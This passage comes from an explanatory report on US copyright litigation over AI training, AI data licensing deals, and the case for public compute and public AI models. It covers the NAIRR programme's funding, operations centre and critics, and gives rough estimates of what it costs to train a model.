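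This is close to the outcome that Carrier and Slater warned about. An established publisher had trained its own AI search function on its headnotes, and the court held that it was not fair use for a newcomer to do much the same. Carrier and Slater had cited a 2000 ruling in favour of Connectix, which copied Sony's software while building a rival way to play PlayStation games. Connectix wanted the parts of the software that copyright doesn't protect, whereas the Third Circuit found the headnotes creative enough to be protected. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) disputes that finding, citing the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways.

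*Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* (Law360) mentions that Ross was already defunct during the appeal, so this ruling did not put it out of business. The ruling's reach is also uncertain. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, thinks its reasoning threatens companies like OpenAI. But Ross's system only retrieved existing text, and a chatbot that drafts emails competes with a novelist much less directly than Ross did with Westlaw.

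Four weeks before the Ross decision, the Justice Department took up part of Slater's argument. In the New York litigation against OpenAI, its lawyers told Judge Sidney Stein that training is fair use and that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licence fees. *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reproduces the passages in which they warned of an "oligopoly" and described the fees as subsidies for old media companies. The lawyers also called the theory of market dilution "deeply flawed".

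The department had received Slater's comment two years earlier, but other sources, including *Copyright Kills Competition*, make the same argument, so the similarity does not prove that his comment influenced the filing. The filing also adds little evidence. The lawyers took no position on whether licensing was practical, and their view differed from that of the head of the US Copyright Office, as Albanese (2026) reports in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*. The filing surprised key government agencies, according to Fischer and Flynn (2026) in *Scoop*.

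Outside groups then filed more than 50 briefs in the OpenAI case, according to Bledsoe (2026) in *WTF now?! #59*. Book publishers had meanwhile sued Meta and Google. Williams (2026) concluded in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that, as of 5 November 2026, US courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work.

### Who has signed licences?

One of those briefs came from the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners and argues that robust licensing markets already exist. The agreements it cites include these:

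| Copyright owner | AI company | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | OpenAI | July 2023 |
| Axel Springer | OpenAI | December 2023 |
| New York Times | Amazon | May 2025 |
| Universal Music Group | Stability AI | October 2025 |
| Getty Images | Perplexity | October 2025 |
| Warner Music Group | Stability AI | November 2025 |
| Major record labels | Klay | November 2025 |
| Universal Music Group | Nvidia | January 2026 |
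| Princeton University Press | Cashmere | August 2026 |

An advocate chose these examples, and some are partnerships to build products, so they do not establish the market price of training data. They fit Slater's prediction about who would be paid, since nearly all the sellers are large media companies. Universal and Warner are also working with Stability AI, the company in his fifty-cent calculation, on tools for making music. Slater expected record companies to help build such tools, though the partners may intend them for musicians to use rather than to replace musicians.

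The buyers fit his argument less well. They include Amazon and Nvidia, but also Klay, Perplexity and Stability AI, which are much smaller. Each deal covers a particular catalogue, though, so none shows that a start-up could license the billions of documents that go into a general-purpose language model.

The agreements give mixed support to Copyhype's prediction that a market would develop if the law protected owners' rights. Most of them came after the June 2025 rulings for Anthropic and Meta, so companies kept buying licences even after two judges had said that training could be fair use. They may have been protecting themselves against a later defeat in court, in which case legal risk led them to buy licences, as Copyhype expects firm rights to do. Or they may have wanted things that fair use doesn't provide, such as well-organised files, new material and permission to show the originals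 to users.

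## What would public computing and public models add, and what has been built?

Slater does not appear to have taken a position on public compute, publicly built models or the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme that gives researchers access to compute, data and models. His website mentions some infrastructure work, but it was for Google Fiber, a private network, where he organised support for local broadband legislation in Nashville and San Francisco. Other people have made the case for public compute and public models. They start from the point that a shared collection of books can give developers lawful data but not the chips they also need.

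### Training, running and adapting a model

A common rule of thumb for the arithmetic needed to train a language model is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The table below applies it to a model the size of the larger Common Pile one and to a hypothetical large model. It assumes a chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour.

| | Small model | Large model |
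|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 400 billion |
| Training tokens | 2 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Operations | 8.4 × 10²² | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip-hours | About 58,000 | 25 million |
| Rental cost | About $146,000 | About $63 million |

These rough figures cover one successful run and exclude staff, data and failed experiments. A university could probably afford the small model, but very few could afford the large one, even if both developers got their books for free.

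So those who already have the most compute may benefit most from shared data. People who work on shared data know this worry. The Public AI Network cites *The Paradox of Open*, an essay by Keller and Tarkowski on how openness can help concentrate power. Both men also worked on the books paper with Slater.

A shared collection of scanned books would give Google little, because it already has its own scans, but it would give a university something it could not otherwise afford. Among large companies, those with plenty of chips but no scanned library would gain most. A books commons could therefore weaken Google's advantage in books and still leave small developers far behind the large companies as a group.

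Running a finished model also costs money. DeepSeek's R1 is free to download, but at one byte per parameter its weights take up 671 gigabytes. A city council that wanted to offer it to tenants would need at least nine chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and more as the number of users grew. R1's smallest distilled version would fit on a laptop, but it is much less capable.

*If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, compares this situation to a free library whose catalogue has grown so large that readers must hire a private guide to find a book. The books are still free, but in practice only people who can pay the guide can use them. Economists call a good like this an impure public good. Ordinary open-source software seldom has this problem, because most of it runs on computers that people already own.

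Public AI's summary of the paper adds that most users also need someone to fine-tune the model, adapt it to their language and build an interface. It concludes that open-source AI needs public AI alongside it, meaning infrastructure and institutions that keep models accessible and govern them in the public interest.

The argument is strongest for training. For running a model, open weights already help more than one would expect from the library comparison, because any company with chips can host the same model and compete on price. The council could rent R1 from the cheapest host. Public hosting would matter more where companies see little profit, as with a language with few speakers, or where the council did not want to send tenants' letters to a private firm.

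### What should governments build?

Providing compute along with the data is the most direct answer to the compute objection. The Public AI Network wants public investment at every layer of the stack, and says public clusters and datasets could cut a start-up's entry costs by millions of dollars. It also wants public utilities that cover the whole stack, so that consumers always have a good, cheap alternative to commercial services.

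The security researcher Bruce Schneier makes a similar argument in *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, which proposes a publicly funded language model on which small businesses, non-profits and individual entrepreneurs could build applications. He also sees a place for AI research inside government, comparable to the federal agencies for energy and medical research. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, he compares the idea to public roads and the postal service and describes it as a counterbalance to corporate AI, which would continue to exist.

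The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy centre directed by the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman, calls for more state ownership. *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) defines public AI partly as layers of the stack that the government owns and operates, such as cloud infrastructure, data and model development. The paper opens by criticising how Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described a choice between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI led by authoritarian states. It argues that this assumes the United States must depend on its leading companies to compete with China.

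Open Future's *White Paper on Public AI*, a summary of the Bertelsmann study, is more cautious about ownership. It recommends that governments coordinate existing resources and organisations at each layer instead of attempting a fully public stack. They should start by strengthening fully open-source models and the software around them. This approach would suit a country that cannot afford to build every layer itself, but it leaves more of the stack privately owned than Vanderbilt would accept.

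The advocates also disagree about regulation. The Public AI Network compares it to a brake, which can slow companies down but cannot steer them, and notes that companies sometimes withdraw from a regulated market. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) presents public AI as both an alternative and a complement to the usual rules. Vanderbilt's definition of public AI includes rules like those for public utilities.

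Such rules could apply to compute directly. A 2026 article in Tech Policy Press calls for a meaningful supply of public compute and some mix of non-discrimination, interconnection and common carrier duties, which would oblige cloud companies to serve customers on fair terms. The rules would stop a cloud company from turning away a rival's start-up. They would do less about the cost, because the start-up would still have to raise the same $63 million as everyone else.

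The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warns that some public compute schemes might simply subsidise the dominant companies, and that public compute alone cannot end dependence on suppliers further up the chain. It advises governments to protect their compute strategies from industry lobbying and to consider conditions on who may use the machines and how. For example, a government could require anyone who trains a model on public chips to publish the weights, which would address the main weakness of the European Union's AI Factories.

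### From the task force to a permanent NAIRR

NAIRR is the main American test of these ideas. In 2020 Congress asked for a plan, and a task force of 12 experts from government, universities and private organisations started work the next year. The NAIRR Task Force (2023) held 11 public meetings and consulted 65 experts. It proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. Most of this would have paid for computing and data resources, with $55 million to $65 million a year for the organisation running NAIRR.

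The programme that followed was much smaller. President Biden included a pilot in his executive order on AI of October 2023, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of American academic science, launched it in January 2024. Thirteen other federal agencies and 28 partners outside government contributed. The Department of Energy offered time on its Summit supercomputer, and companies offered their own products:

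| Company | Pledge to the pilot |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing on its cloud platform |
| Microsoft | $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud |
| Datavant | $2.6 million in access to privacy-preserving data tools and in staff expertise |
| Vocareum | $2.4 million in online notebooks and cloud resources for 20,000 students |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits for research on safety and social impacts, and up to $250,000 for historically Black colleges and minority-serving institutions |
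| Anthropic | Access to Claude for 10 researchers working on climate change |

The pledges with a dollar value total about $57 million, including $50 million from Nvidia and Microsoft. Another partner pledged a million chip-hours. Under the assumptions in the first table, those hours would be enough to train the small model 17 times, or to complete 4% of one training run for the large model.

The donations also illustrate the Ada Lovelace Institute's warning, since a graduate student who learns on Azure or Nvidia's platform may well become a paying customer later. The gifts still have value for the student, who might otherwise have had no access to such machines.

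The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026). President Trump had revoked Biden's order by then, but an NSF spokesman told FedScoop that the pilot was still running. In September 2026 NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run a permanent operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the award is $35 million over five years. The centre will run a national portal, train and support users, and coordinate the agencies, universities and companies that supply the resources.

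The award is $7 million a year, about 12% of what the task force had wanted for the organisation in charge. According to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, the money covers operations, management and coordination, but not direct research or infrastructure purchases. More equipment may come through a separate programme of state and regional AI hubs, for which NSF announced $100 million in August 2026.

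NAIRR's size is hard to express as an annual budget because so much of it is donated credits and time on other agencies' machines. The priced pledges, the operations award and the hubs add up to about $192 million over several years. Sieker and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's infrastructure alone cost $1.6 billion, more than eight times as much. The comparison is somewhat unfair to NAIRR because it leaves out the federal supercomputers that researchers can use, but it gives an idea of how far the programme is from letting universities train models as large as those of the leading companies.

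Congress has been slow to pass a law specifically for NAIRR. The House Science Committee approved such a bill, the CREATE AI Act, in September 2024 (Axios, 2024), but it did not become law. Four senators from both parties reintroduced the Senate version on 29 April 2026, according to MeriTalk. In June the committee approved the House version by 29 votes to none, but the bill still had to pass both chambers.

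FedScoop lists two trade groups, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Business Software Alliance, among the bill's supporters. Their support suggests that much of the industry does not see NAIRR as a competitor. NAIRR gives researchers access to company products rather than offering the public a rival chatbot.

### How public is NAIRR?

NAIRR does best on public access, though only for a limited public. NSF counts more than 800 research projects since 2024, and Bruch cites about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states. The next phase should also give start-ups and small businesses ways to gain access. A tenant with a broken boiler cannot use NAIRR to write a letter, and would benefit only if a researcher's work eventually led to a better or cheaper service. NAIRR was never meant to provide the universal access that the Public AI Network envisions.

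NAIRR has the ordinary accountability controls of a federal programme. NSF answers to Congress, and the task force met in public. The operations centre will have a user forum and other feedback channels, which should help researchers improve the service. But users can only advise, and people outside research and education have no comparable role. This falls well short of the binding public control the network wanted.

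Permanence is the weakest of the three features. NSF calls the operations centre part of a sustained national capability, but the award lasts five years and the companies made their pledges for the pilot. A statute would make NAIRR harder to abolish, but Congress would still have to fund it each year. NAIRR also does little to keep what researchers build with it public, unless their grants or the access rules require it.

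In 2023, when the pilot was still a plan, Schneier told Inside AI Policy that NAIRR was "a start" and could become the foundation for a public option. That seems about right. A public body would also have to build or adapt a model and run it for ordinary users. Alia, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's language model, shows that a public institution can do the first of these. Running a popular service means paying for chips for as long as people use it.

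### Does the government need its own stack?

Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer, doubts that the public sector could reproduce the industry's work and thinks the advocates overlook arrangements that already succeed. *A critique of the call for public AI* (Lockwood, 2024) responds to the Vanderbilt paper, which he criticises for treating defence contracting as the government's only way to work with industry. NSF and the Department of Energy have funded national research infrastructure for decades. The contractor UT-Battelle, for example, runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the government, and companies such as IBM and HPE build computers for such laboratories.

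Lockwood also points out that the industry's own stack includes open-source software, which probably makes up most of it. A government that rebuilt the whole stack would spend a great deal of money on software it could have had for free.

NAIRR supports Slater's point about partnerships. Two university supercomputing centres with long experience run it, and they plan to connect existing facilities instead of building a separate system. The programme reached hundreds of research teams within three years, which a new federal agency with its own data centres might not have done.

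His point about open source is less damaging to the case for public AI, because advocates can use it too. If most of the software is already open, a public body can concentrate on chips, data and perhaps a model. Matching the best commercial models would mean duplicating much of their developers' work, at a cost far beyond NAIRR's. Adapting an open-weight model for a public service would take much less work and money.

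The Vanderbilt group does not seem to have replied directly to Lockwood, but Open Future's position comes close to a reply. Open Future accepts that a fully public stack is unrealistic and asks governments to direct public money towards open models and shared resources. Schneier's counterbalance does not require a public copy of the whole industry either. Lockwood's criticism therefore applies mainly to the Vanderbilt version, in which the state would own and operate whole layers.

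The partnerships he praises were also set up to provide scientists with computers. They do that well, but neither Oak Ridge nor San Diego has the job of offering AI to the general public or giving people a say in how companies develop it. Their record is good evidence that a government can obtain and run large machines with industry's help, but much weaker evidence that a public body could run a chatbot for millions of people or keep it good enough that they would choose it over a commercial one.
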